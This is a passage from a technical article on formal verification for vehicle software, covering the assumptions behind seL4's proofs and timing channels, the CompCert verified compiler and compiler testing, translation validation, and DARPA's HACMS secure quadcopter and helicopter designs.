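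The proofs assume that the **hardware** behaves as modelled, which requires that nobody has tampered with it and that it is operating within its limits. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If one of those bits is in a page table, the program might gain access to another program's memory without making any improper kernel calls.

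The assumption about **direct memory access** (DMA) is probably the most troublesome for a vehicle. Cameras, network cards and disks often write data to memory without involving the processor, at an address supplied by a device driver. An attacker who controls the driver could supply an address inside the kernel, and the device would overwrite it. Page tables do not prevent this because they apply only to the processor's accesses.

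Many machines have a second translation unit, called an IOMMU or System MMU, which can restrict devices in the same way, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions of the kernel takes it into account. For the theorems to apply, a designer has to avoid DMA or verify the drivers that control it. Isolating an unverified driver in its own address space, one of the main attractions of a microkernel, is therefore not enough when its device uses DMA. Even without DMA, a driver on some processors can halt the machine by writing to a read-only device register, so such drivers also need verification or a verified component that checks their accesses.

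The last assumption is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. This assumption affects only confidentiality, and the seL4 developers know it is false.

### Timing channels and time protection

The model specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. On a real processor, the time depends on what other programs have been doing. In an attack called Prime+Probe, A fills part of the cache with its own data and waits for B to run. B's memory accesses push out some of A's data. When A runs again, it times its own reads, and the slow ones show which parts of the cache B used. If B looked up a table entry whose position depended on a secret key, A has learned something about the key. A compromised B could also use the cache to send A a message.

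Noninterference still holds in the model during such an attack. The two states look the same to A because the model omits what the cache contains and how long a read takes.

The kernel itself has a timing channel. It handles system calls with interrupts mostly switched off, so a domain that makes a call just before its time slice ends can delay the next domain's start. Murray and colleagues suggest that the kernel could refuse calls near the end of a slice, given a proven limit on how long a call can take. In 2013 they doubted that anyone could fully eliminate timing channels on ordinary processors, and recommended reducing how fast these channels can carry information.

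Researchers at UNSW have since tried to do better with "time protection". Its main principle, set out by Ge and colleagues in 2019 and explained by Sison, is that the operating system must either divide each shared part of the processor between domains or reset it before another domain runs. The kernel can divide the larger caches by "colouring". A page's physical address determines which part of the cache holds its data, so the kernel can give A and B pages that use different parts. This wastes memory because the hardware fixes the number of parts and makes them all the same size.

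The smaller caches, the TLB and the branch predictor cannot be divided this way, so the kernel must clear them whenever it switches domains. The time this takes can depend on what the previous domain did. The kernel must therefore wait until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest possible switch, before it starts the next domain.

Ge and colleagues tested time protection on x86 and two Arm platforms. It measurably reduced leaks wherever the hardware supported it, but none of the processors supported it fully. They had no instruction for clearing many of the small internal tables, and some of these could not be switched off, so some channels stayed open. On x86, clearing the smallest cache meant clearing all the larger ones too, which was very slow. No platform had a hardware mechanism for waiting, but waiting in software worked.

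The UNSW group and ETH Zürich have since built the missing features into an open-source RISC-V platform called Cheshire. A single instruction, fence.t, clears all the state inside a processor core and waits until a set time. The platform's largest cache can be divided into parts of different sizes, and the kernel can clear each part separately. These features also make a proof more feasible, because without them software has to fill a cache with known data instead of clearing it. Proving that this works would require an exact model of how the cache chooses which data to replace, which manufacturers are unlikely to publish.

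By 2026 the researchers had formalised what time protection requires of the hardware, but they were still adding time protection to seL4's proofs. The completed theorem will hold only on processors that provide the required features. seL4's existing confidentiality theorem covers stored data but not timing, so designers who rely on it must deal with timing separately.

### Verification status in August 2026

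Each proof covers a specific kernel configuration on a specific type of processor. The table below combines the project's list of verified configurations with announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs.

| Configuration | Proved | Unproved or in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system initialisation | Boot code, as in every configuration |
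| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) with virtual machines | Functional correctness (announced April 2024), integrity (April 2025), confidentiality (21 August 2026) | System initialisation (started), machine code |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code | Optimised code for sending messages |
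| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness | Integrity, confidentiality, optimised message code, virtual machines |
| Mixed-criticality (MCS) on 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness (29 June 2026) | Integrity and confidentiality |
| Mixed-criticality (MCS) on Arm | Correctness of the 32-bit design | 32-bit C code, 64-bit version |
| Domain schedules loaded at run time | Implementation verified (released 31 March 2026, announced 1 June) | None announced |
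| Several processor cores | None | One separate kernel per core (work reported April 2026) |

The entry for machine code on RISC-V rests on Trustworthy Systems, because the list of configurations mentions it only for 32-bit Arm.

The August 2026 proof matters for vehicles that run Linux in a virtual machine beside critical software, because 64-bit Arm is now the only architecture in the table that supports virtual machines and has proofs of both integrity and confidentiality.

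Mixed-criticality systems (MCS) run critical and less critical programs on the same processor. seL4's MCS configuration lets a designer limit how much processor time each program gets, so that a less critical program cannot take the time a critical one needs. Proofcraft considers this configuration indispensable for uses such as cars. As of August 2026, however, the proofs of integrity and confidentiality covered only the kernel without MCS.

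Domain schedules used to be compiled into the kernel, so each domain's share of time was fixed while the system ran. Since version 15.0.0, software can load schedules at run time (seL4, 2026). A vehicle could use long slices while its virtual machines start up, then switch to short ones so that every domain responds quickly. Each schedule is still fixed while it is in use, as the confidentiality proof requires.

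When seL4 runs on several cores, the proofs' assumption that the kernel handles one event at a time no longer holds. Proofcraft's approach runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, while applications can use several cores at once. Most of the existing proof remains usable because each copy still runs on one core. The ordinary multicore version, in which all cores share one kernel, remains unverified.

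Coverage of boards has improved faster. In a presentation from about 2024, the seL4 developers reported that 18 of 32 configurations (56%) were verified. By November 2025, every supported Arm platform had at least one verified configuration, according to the notes for version 14.0.0 (seL4, 2025).

### Bugs outside the proofs

Version 14.0.0 fixed a critical bug on x86 processors with virtual-machine support, which no proof covers. A program could crash the whole system by creating several virtual-processor objects from the same piece of untyped memory. The bug had been present since version 4.0.0. To exploit it, an attacker needed capabilities to untyped memory and to a capability table, which systems with a fixed set of components don't usually give to ordinary programs. The same release fixed several multicore bugs and a use-after-free error in the x86 code.

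Lyons and colleagues describe two more critical crashes, both in unverified Arm configurations. In the multicore version with virtual machines, a program could make the kernel follow a null pointer by sending an interrupt to a virtual processor that had no thread. On 64-bit Arm without virtual machines, a program could crash the kernel by asking it to discard cached data for a page the program could not write to. Lyons and colleagues also report that user programs on RISC-V could reach device registers the kernel depends on for its timer, until version 13.0.0 removed this access.

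The developers who wrote seL4's verified code still made null-pointer and use-after-free errors in the kernel's unverified parts. Functional correctness rules out such errors, so these bugs are decent evidence that the proofs make a difference. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was completed.

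This record is impressive, but it depends partly on how the project classifies defects. The project treats the cache bug, for example, as a failure of the proofs' assumptions, even though its developers acknowledged that the bug broke functional correctness in one sense. This distinction would not matter to someone attacking a real system.

A bug in the 64-bit Arm version is harder to classify. When a virtual machine's supervising program changed the machine's timer settings, the kernel could undo the change. The seL4 project credits two people with finding the bug independently, one of them while working on the integrity proof. The configuration already had a functional correctness proof, so either the specification allowed the same behaviour or the fault was in something the proof assumed was correct.

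Even in verified configurations, seL4's developers have found small defects in every area that the proofs leave out. They list these areas as hardware assumptions, boot code and assumptions about the compiler.

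## CompCert and the step from source code to machine code

The 2009 proof about seL4 covered C code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a function that stores 1 in x and 255 in y, using a different one-byte number type for each, and returns the result of the test x > y. It should return 0, for false, but the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced machine code that returned 1 at every optimisation level. A correct proof about the source would not have protected anyone running the program from this error. If the test had checked that a position was inside a buffer, the compiled program could have had an overflow that was absent from the source.

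A compiler can also undermine a proof without containing a bug. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer or following a null pointer, and places no limits on what a program does once one occurs. Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. The developers of Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted code, once reorganised some code so that it shifted 1 by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers. Because such a shift is undefined, the compiler could turn a security check into an instruction that did nothing. A proof that assumed a definite result for the shift would not have applied to the program that ran.

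### CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it introduces no such errors. Xavier Leroy and others at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. The main theorem in CompCert's manual applies to every source program S and every compiled program C. If B(P) is the set of observable behaviours of a program P, the theorem implies:

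if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then B(C) ⊆ B(S).

This is the refinement relation from the seL4 proof, but it holds for every program CompCert accepts. C lets the compiler make some choices, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source.

A program's observable behaviour is its input and output, and whether it runs forever, ends normally or ends in an error. Input and output include every access to "volatile" variables, which programs use to communicate with devices. Observable behaviour excludes running time and memory use, so the theorem does not guarantee that an encryption routine written to take the same time for every key will still do so after compilation.

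The first condition lets the compiler reject a program. CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the example of a function with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables, which could not run on any 32-bit machine. A compiler that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that CompCert is useful.

The second condition means more work for the programmer, because if the source program S reaches undefined behaviour, the compiled code C must match it up to that point but may do anything afterwards. A program with a buffer overflow is still vulnerable after CompCert has compiled it. Someone has to rule out undefined behaviour separately, for example with a proof about the source like seL4's. Once they have shown that all behaviours of S belong to some acceptable set Σ, all behaviours of C do too, because B(C) ⊆ B(S) ⊆ Σ.

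### Fifteen passes and their proofs

C and assembly language are too different to relate in one step, so CompCert goes through eight intermediate languages:

| Language | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Clight | Expressions have no side effects, and their order of evaluation is fixed |
| C#minor | Operations that depended on C's types are explicit |
| Cminor | Local variables whose address the program uses have a place in memory |
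| CminorSel | Operations match those the processor offers |
| RTL | The program is a graph of simple instructions with unlimited registers |
| LTL | Real registers and memory slots replace the unlimited ones |
| Linear | The graph is a list of instructions with jumps |
| Mach | Each function's working memory has an exact layout |

The compiler makes 15 passes over the program. Some translate it into the next language, and others optimise it, mostly in RTL. Each language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of the steps its programs can take. Each pass has its own simulation proof.

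Most of these proofs run in the opposite direction to seL4's. The seL4 team showed that the abstract machine could follow every step of the detailed one. For a compiler it is easier to start from the source, because one source instruction often becomes several machine instructions, and it is awkward to say which source state corresponds to the middle of such a sequence. The proof therefore shows:

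if R(s, t) holds and the source program can step from s to s′, then the compiled program can go from t, with the same input and output, to some t′ for which R(s′, t′) holds.

The proof for a compiler pass shows that the compiled program can do what the source does. The lower-level languages are deterministic, so a program given the same inputs has only one possible behaviour, and the compiled program therefore cannot do anything else. If the pass has removed an instruction, the compiled program may take no step when the source takes one. The proof must then show that this cannot continue forever, since otherwise an endless loop in the source could correspond to a compiled program that has stopped.

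Because refinement is transitive, the 15 results together imply that the final assembly code refines the source code. A developer who adds an optimisation in one of the existing languages has to prove refinement only for the new pass.

Some passes rely on unverified code. For example, an ordinary OCaml program selects which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a verified checker checks the result. A bad result can stop the compilation but cannot lead to wrong code.

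### One small optimisation

Suppose a program tests whether x = c₁ or x < c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If c₁ < c₂, the compiler can drop the first half of the test. To justify this, one must prove that for every x, given c₁ < c₂:

(x = c₁ or x < c₂) if and only if x < c₂.

The right-to-left direction is immediate. In the left-to-right direction, only the case x = c₁ needs an argument, and in that case x < c₂ because c₁ < c₂.

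For the simulation, R can be defined to hold when both programs are at corresponding points and all their variables have equal values. The result above shows that both tests give the same answer, so both programs take the same branch and R still holds. The proof must also show that the change does not affect input or output. If x were volatile, the original test could read a device twice where the new one reads it once, so the compiler could not make this change.

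LLVM, another widely used compiler, performed this optimisation with a faulty safety check. It reduced "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. The check compared the constants as unsigned numbers, and −3 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293, so 0 counted as the smaller constant. A proof would have failed at the step from x = c₁ to x < c₂, because that step requires c₁ to be less than c₂ as signed numbers. According to Yang and colleagues, faulty safety checks were the most common cause of the wrong-code bugs they found.

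### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues found the LLVM bug with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith builds each program from a grammar for part of C. It discards any piece that could lead to undefined behaviour and wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow, so the program should have only one correct meaning. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If a compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was presumably wrong. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

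"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off.

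CompCert was among the 11 compilers that Yang and colleagues tested. They found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which prepares C text for the verified passes and was itself unverified at the time. In one case CompCert treated the test −1 ≤ (1 && x) as false, although it is always true because 1 && x is either 0 or 1. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's conversions between numeric types.

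Two further bugs involved the formal definition of PowerPC assembly language. The definition set no limit on the offset in a certain instruction, which has only 16 bits for it, so CompCert could generate an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. The proof did not rule this out because it assumed the definition was correct. The assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

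After these repairs, Yang and colleagues tested the 2011 development version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code. Of the 79 GCC bugs, 49 were in the "middle end", where most optimisation takes place, but they found no bugs of that type in CompCert. This is strong evidence for the proof, although CompCert also performed fewer optimisations, which left fewer opportunities for error, and Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers.

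Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later tested CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 on a million random programs each and again found no wrong code. With optimisation switched off, GCC made one error and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, made none. Regehr argued that CompCert was still useful because it produces faster code than those compilers do without optimisation, and with optimisation they would have miscompiled a few of the programs. Leroy replied that Csmith had also exposed several cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, a kind of failure the theorem permits.

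### What users of CompCert still trust

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked for everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof. People have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but Monniaux and Boulmé considered it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers had accidentally used such a bug to prove a faulty optimisation correct and that testing had then missed the fault. CompCert's users must also trust the tool that translates the compiler from Rocq into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no error in either that had led CompCert to miscompile a program.

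The definition of C caused a few real problems. One test program had a global array `t` with three one-byte elements and a local array `t` with four. The line declaring the local array also declared another array with the size of `t`. The C standard requires four bytes for this other array, but CompCert used the size of the global `t` and reserved three. A program that relied on the standard could then have written past the end of the array.

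Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which the proof does not cover. The verified passes produce a data structure that describes assembly instructions, and unverified code expands some of these instructions and prints them as text. For some instructions that multiply and add in one operation, CompCert printed the arguments in the wrong order. The code for copying a block of memory also incorrectly checked whether two of its registers were the same, so CompCert silently produced wrong code for four types of processor.

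A subtler error was that some registers were missing from the lists of those that these expanded instructions overwrite. This seems to have done no harm, because CompCert never stored anything lasting in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that stored lasting values there, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, so a verified optimisation could in theory remove a program's check for running out of memory. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation that did this.

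None of the bugs they examined was in the verified parts. They recommended systematic testing of the last stage and remarked that academic researchers pay more attention to the translation into OCaml, where no such bugs had turned up.

CompCert's proof also doesn't cover the assembler or the linker, which joins separately compiled files. CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional language related to OCaml, needs no separate assembler because it generates machine code directly. Its developers have also compiled the compiler with itself inside the proof assistant HOL4, so users don't have to trust another compiler to build it. Ramana Kumar and colleagues argued in 2018 that this is safer than going through a language such as OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé were less sure, because machine instructions and calling conventions are hard to model correctly, and everyday use has tested OCaml's code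 generator much more. They noted that CakeML had a problem on MIPS-64 processors similar to CompCert's oversized PowerPC offset.

### CompCert in 2026

According to its manual, CompCert now has proofs for about 90% of its algorithms, including all optimisations and code generation. The rest is still a source of bugs. The release notes for version 3.17 (February 2026), reproduced in NewReleases' *AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, list fixes to how CompCert prepares "switch" statements and evaluates constant expressions, which are both tasks for the unverified part of the front end.

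CompCert is free for research and personal use, and the German company AbsInt sells a commercial version. AbsInt also sells Valex, a tool that checks the executable against the assembly code CompCert generates, which reduces the need to trust the assembler and linker.

In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that its compiler had been qualified for a new computer in the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional passenger aircraft. Aviation regulators expect evidence that such software meets the DO-178C standard, which has supplements on formal methods and software tools. The project reported that, for the first time, developers of critical avionics software could count their use of a compiler towards that evidence. Otherwise, they normally need extra tests and reviews of the generated assembly code. A proof alone was evidently not enough for the qualification, which took what the project called a "huge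 effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus.

### Checking the output of an ordinary compiler

The seL4 developers tried CompCert on their kernel and decided against it. The main objection in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, is that CompCert's definition of C might differ from the one in seL4's proof, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard. CompCert's definition is also written in Rocq and seL4's in Isabelle/HOL, two proof assistants whose logics are not directly compatible.

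They used translation validation instead. An ordinary compiler, GCC, produces the machine code, and a separate tool then tries to prove that this particular output matches the source. The tool works in three stages:

1. It takes the model of the C code that seL4's correctness proof uses and converts it into a graph of simple operations, with a proof in Isabelle/HOL that the conversion is correct.
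2. A decompiler reads the machine code and works out what each function computes. It proves the result in HOL4, using a detailed model of Arm processors that researchers at Cambridge have tested against real hardware. The tool converts this result into a graph too.
3. The tool compares the two graphs with the help of SMT solvers, which are programs that search for values that make a logical formula true.

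One of their examples is a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 for two unsigned 32-bit numbers. GCC compiles it to an addition, a right shift by one place and a return. The decompiler proves that these instructions add the two inputs and shift the sum. The solver then looks for values of i and j for which the two versions differ, and finds none. The function has the same overflow problem as Bentley's binary search, but validation does not detect it because the source and the machine code give the same wrong answer.

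Loops need more work because a solver cannot follow an unlimited number of repetitions. The tool searches for a point in the C loop and a point in the compiled loop where the two programs' variables correspond. It then proves by induction that the variables correspond on every repetition. The first promising pair of points worked for 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, while the hardest loop took 84 attempts.

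Sewell, Myreen and Klein ran the tool on about 9,500 lines of C, which GCC had compiled to 11,736 instructions. At GCC's first optimisation level, the tool succeeded for 234 of 260 functions. Of the other 26, 21 directly control the hardware and had no proof at the C level either, three were start-up functions with nested loops, and two belonged to an optional fast path for messages. At the second optimisation level, which seL4 normally uses, the tool succeeded for 145 of the 225 functions it paired. System calls are 15 to 20% slower at the first level than at the second.

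They found no compiler bugs, although the seL4 team had run into some earlier and worked around them. They did find small mismatches between how GCC treats C and how seL4's proof models it. They also had to change the kernel's source slightly, for example to remove unused gaps in data structures, which the tool could not handle.

### Trust, coverage and speed

Validation removes the compiler, assembler and linker from seL4's trusted computing base. If a malicious compiler of the kind Thompson described planted a back door in one of the checked functions, the proof for that function should fail. CompCert offers weaker protection against this attack, because a malicious OCaml compiler could alter CompCert itself.

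Users of validation have to trust other software. The tool's final comparison depends on the SMT solvers, and the conversion of the decompiled functions into a graph has not been proved correct. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating the comparison inside Isabelle/HOL to reduce the dependence on the solvers. The proof also doesn't cover loading the finished program into memory.

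CompCert covers many more programs than the seL4 tool. It accepts almost all of standard C and generates code for PowerPC, Arm, x86 and RISC-V, and its proof applies to each new program without further work. The seL4 tool works only for C written under restrictions like seL4's, and in 2013 it could not handle nested loops. It can also fail on correct machine code because it depends on guesses about how GCC arranges data, which the developers had to adjust several times when they changed GCC versions. However, as Sewell argued in his 2017 thesis, it can handle many complicated optimisations that nobody has verified individually.

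On 64-bit Arm processors, code from CompCert runs at about 90% of the speed of code from GCC's first optimisation level, and it does worse on calculations with large matrices because CompCert does not optimise loops. Validation lets seL4 use GCC's code directly, but in 2013 the comparison took 59 minutes at the first optimisation level and almost four and a half hours at the second, and decompilation took another six to eight hours. CompCert needs no such check because its developers did the proof in advance.

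The approach requires someone to build the tool for each type of processor. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes versions for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture on which seL4's proof reached machine code. When a reader asked about 64-bit Arm, Heiser replied that the validation "wouldn't be too bad" but would be of little use until the C code had a proof. The C code now has that proof but the machine code does not, so a vehicle running seL4 on such a processor still depends on a correct compiler.

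## How DARPA's HACMS programme rebuilt its vehicles

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to make vehicles resistant to cyber-attack by keeping vulnerabilities out of their software, instead of patching them after they were found. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the programme's air team, which worked from August 2012 to April 2017. The company's *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) is the team's final report. The University of Minnesota worked on the modelling tools, the software company Galois created a programming language called Ivory, and Data61, the successor to NICTA, contributed seL4.

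The team first tried its methods on a modified commercial quadcopter. Boeing then applied them to its Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. HACMS also had ground vehicles, including a heavy transport truck and a robot called GVR-Bot, which ran a combination of seL4 and Linux. A Red Team of professional attackers with access to the designs and source code tested the aircraft after each phase.

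Most of the software on these vehicles was not formally verified. Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the approach works when a system's architecture is enough to enforce the desired security property, perhaps with help from a few small trusted components. The engineers therefore had to divide each vehicle's software so that untrusted parts could not do serious harm.

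### What the aircraft had to withstand

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe two limits to what the air team tried to prevent in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. First, an authorised user may issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, because the team did not want to decide in advance what a military operator might need to do. The aircraft checks that a command is well formed and comes from an authorised sender, but not whether it is sensible. Second, someone who takes over an authorised user's identity can do whatever that user could, and the team saw no straightforward defence against this.

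An attacker can always jam an aircraft's radio link or flood its receiver with messages, so no design can guarantee that a command will arrive. The HACMS team therefore required the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands, to act promptly on authorised ones while the link works, and to follow a preset plan if the link fails. It developed more detailed requirements from public catalogues of known attacks and common software weaknesses.

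### A model of the whole system

The engineers began by describing each aircraft's computers, programs and connections in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), an industry standard for embedded systems. For example, the model specifies that one program on the quadcopter runs every millisecond, takes between 10 and 100 microseconds, has priority 150 and exchanges certain types of data with certain other programs. It does not describe how the program works. If the model shows no connection between two components, no data may pass between them.

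A tool called AGREE checks whether the components would behave correctly together. Engineers give each component a contract of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. AGREE then tries to prove that the whole system meets its requirements if every component satisfies its contract. If it can't, it produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which a requirement fails.

The helicopter uses a NATO protocol that gives ground stations different levels of control. A station needs level 3 to operate the camera, level 4 to navigate, and level 5 to launch and recover the aircraft as well. It requests a level r by sending an authorisation request, which passes through two components:

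- The **authentication component** checks incoming messages. It guarantees that 1 ≤ r ≤ 5 in any request it passes on.
- The **level manager** keeps track of the current level L. It assumes that 1 ≤ r ≤ 5. It guarantees that it will set L to r when a station asks for control with r > 3, and that it will forward a navigation command only if L is 4 or 5.

The model connects the authentication component's output to the level manager's input, so r is the same on both sides. The authentication component's guarantee therefore satisfies the level manager's assumption, and AGREE can use the level manager's guarantees. These imply the system-wide requirement that no navigation command passes the level manager while L is below 4.

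If the authentication component let through a request with r = 9, the level manager would set L to 9, because 9 is greater than 3. The contract permits no commands at level 9, so the helicopter would ignore everything the ground station sent until it received another authorisation request. The helicopter would be out of control even if both components worked exactly as their programmers intended, because each programmer had left it to the other to check r.

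AGREE also exposed a badly stated requirement. The team had expected to prove that the helicopter could enter its manual waypoint mode only at level 4 or 5. AGREE found a counterexample in which a station at level 4 commands the mode change and then gives up control before the change is complete, so the helicopter enters the mode at level 0. Rockwell Collins suspected that the requirement should have referred to the level at which the command arrived.

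These proofs are much weaker evidence than those about seL4. The team's model treated programs as never interrupting each other and new messages as overwriting previous ones instead of joining a queue, though the team knew that both assumptions were false. It argued that the first did not affect the results because each program runs for only a small part of its period, but for the second it claimed only that the results still gave some assurance. AGREE also does not examine the components' code, so someone must show separately that each component's code meets its contract. Cofer and colleagues accept testing as one way to do this.

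Another tool, Resolute, deals mainly with how the model is put together. It builds an assurance case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on smaller claims or on evidence. One claim was that the quadcopter's motor controller receives only commands that have passed through decryption. A component satisfies this claim if every connection into it either carries sensor data or meets two conditions:

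- nothing can alter the messages on the connection
- the messages come from the decryption component, or from another component that satisfies the claim.

Resolute applies this rule backwards from the motor controller. When an early model included a safety controller that could bypass decryption, the argument failed. The real quadcopter had seven times as many software components as the early model, and some of its data flowed in loops, which the rule could not handle. The team had Resolute find every component that data could reach before decryption and check that none had access to the motor controller.

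Resolute's result is only as reliable as the evidence its rules accept. One of Rockwell Collins's example rules treats a program's memory as protected if the model specifies seL4 as the program's operating system, but Resolute doesn't check whether seL4's proofs cover the configuration in use.

### Components in Ivory

The engineers wrote many of the components in Ivory, which a tool translates into C. Galois embedded Ivory in Haskell, so Haskell's type checker rejects unsafe programs before the tool generates any C. Ivory has no null pointers or pointer arithmetic, and programs cannot request extra memory while they run. An index into a ten-element array has a type whose only values are 0 to 9. A program therefore cannot read past the end of the array, but a calculation that should give 10 can wrap round to 0 and select the wrong element. Boeing's engineers warned that such mistakes can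 be hard to find.

The type checker cannot rule out arithmetic overflow, so the tool adds checks to the C code. The quadcopter's flight software had about 2,500 of them. The team hoped to prove that none would ever fail, but the program was too large for the automatic checker they tried. The programmer decides what happens when a check fails, and may choose to do nothing.

Nobody had completed a proof that the C code generated from Ivory is memory-safe. Rockwell Collins acknowledges that this gives less assurance than fully verified tools such as CompCert would. The final report mentions CompCert only in this comparison, so the air team apparently did not use it. Boeing compiled the helicopter's generated code with an off-the-shelf C compiler, which could have had wrong-code bugs like those that Yang and colleagues found with Csmith.

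### From the model to a running system

A tool called Trusted Build uses the AADL model and the components' source code to generate the operating system's configuration and the glue code that passes messages between components. For computers that run seL4, it generates input for CAmkES, a platform that turns components and connections into seL4's kernel objects. Each component gets at least one thread, its own address space and its own capabilities. CAmkES implements calls between components as messages through an endpoint, signals as notifications, and shared data as memory that both components can access.

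CAmkES also generates the list of objects and capabilities that seL4's initialisation program uses to set up the system. According to Klein and colleagues, a system the size of the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of these, and a mistake in setting them up could open a forbidden channel. Once they are in place, seL4 enforces the model's connections.

In the first version of the glue code, a component that called another had to wait for an answer, so an attacker who controlled the second could leave the first waiting forever. The team fixed this by placing a small component between the two to hold messages in a queue. The sender and receiver call only this component, and a tool generates an Isabelle/HOL proof that its queue works correctly.

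CAmkES can also produce proofs that a call to another component has the same effect as a call within one program. These proofs assume that the glue code on both sides is intact, so they don't cover a connection to a Linux system that an attacker may control. Most of Trusted Build had no proof, but Rockwell Collins considered its transformations simple enough for people to check that the result matches the model.

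The team nevertheless ran into a buffer overflow between code from two of its tools, Ivory and Trusted Build. Each tool had generated a declaration of the same data structure. Ivory's code treated a buffer in that structure as 300 bytes long, but Trusted Build's declaration gave it only 67. When the Ivory code filled the buffer with zeros, it wrote more than 230 bytes past the end and overwrote the return address, which crashed the program. Neither tool could detect the mismatch, and C compilers and linkers do not compare declarations in separate files.

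Device drivers caused even more trouble. One driver did not clear an interrupt properly, which eventually made the quadcopter's software fail under heavy load. The team fixed this only two weeks before its second-phase demonstration. In another case, a driver's clock ran 33% slow. seL4's proofs do not cover drivers, which depend on hardware whose documentation is often wrong.

### Inside the quadcopter

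The quadcopter has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. A simple vehicle network called a CAN bus connects them. A flight command goes through the mission computer as follows:

1. The radio driver receives an encrypted message and passes it to the decryption component.
2. The decryption component uses a secret key to check that the message came from the ground station and that nobody has altered it. It discards any message that fails the check.
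3. A central server component receives the decrypted command and sends it towards the flight computer.
4. A framing component splits the command into pieces of up to eight bytes, and the CAN driver puts them on the bus.

The camera software and a Wi-Fi link that sends video to the ground run in a Linux virtual machine. The team treated everything in this virtual machine as potentially hostile. It connects to only one other component, the server, and may send it only the positions of rectangles drawn around objects of a chosen colour.

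An attacker who takes complete control of Linux through the Wi-Fi link cannot write to the CAN bus, because the virtual machine has no capability for the CAN driver. Sending a false flight command to the server will not work either, since the server accepts only rectangles from Linux. Forging a radio message from the ground station requires the key, which is in memory that Linux cannot read. The attacker can still send false rectangles, stop the camera or replace the video.

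An attacker who took over the radio driver would have more control over the link, because the driver can drop messages. But the driver has no access to the key, so it cannot forge commands, and the encryption scheme also protects against replaying old ones.

Klein and colleagues assume that the cryptography is strong and correctly implemented. In their simplified version of the design, a single cryptography component stands between the radio, Linux and the CAN driver, and it is the only component whose behaviour they need to trust. The real design also has the server, the framing component and the CAN driver after the decryption step. Any of these could send the flight computer an unauthorised command. The team generated the first two from Ivory, which protects them from memory errors but not from logic errors, and wrote the CAN driver by hand in C.

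The argument also depends on seL4 isolating the virtual machine. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the version of seL4 that supported virtual machines on Arm had a functional correctness proof, but the integrity and confidentiality proofs did not yet cover it. The air team had also specified the System MMU, which restricts devices' direct memory access, but had left it out of the proof.

The flight computer is too small to have hardware memory protection, so it cannot run seL4. It runs eChronos, a simpler operating system from Data61. The developers of eChronos proved, in a detailed model, that the highest-priority ready task always runs. Without memory protection, a bug in any program could corrupt all the others, which is one reason the team rewrote the flight software in Ivory. During demonstration flights, the flight computer also took commands directly from a hobby radio controller, kept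 as a safety measure. This link bypassed the mission computer and all its checks.

### Rebuilding the helicopter

The Unmanned Little Bird is about 32 feet long and weighs 4,700 pounds. Its mission computer originally ran about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Its flight computer ran about 20,000 lines of C, which repeated the same cycle of tasks 50 times a second. The team could not rewrite all this software at once, so Boeing replaced it in three phases.

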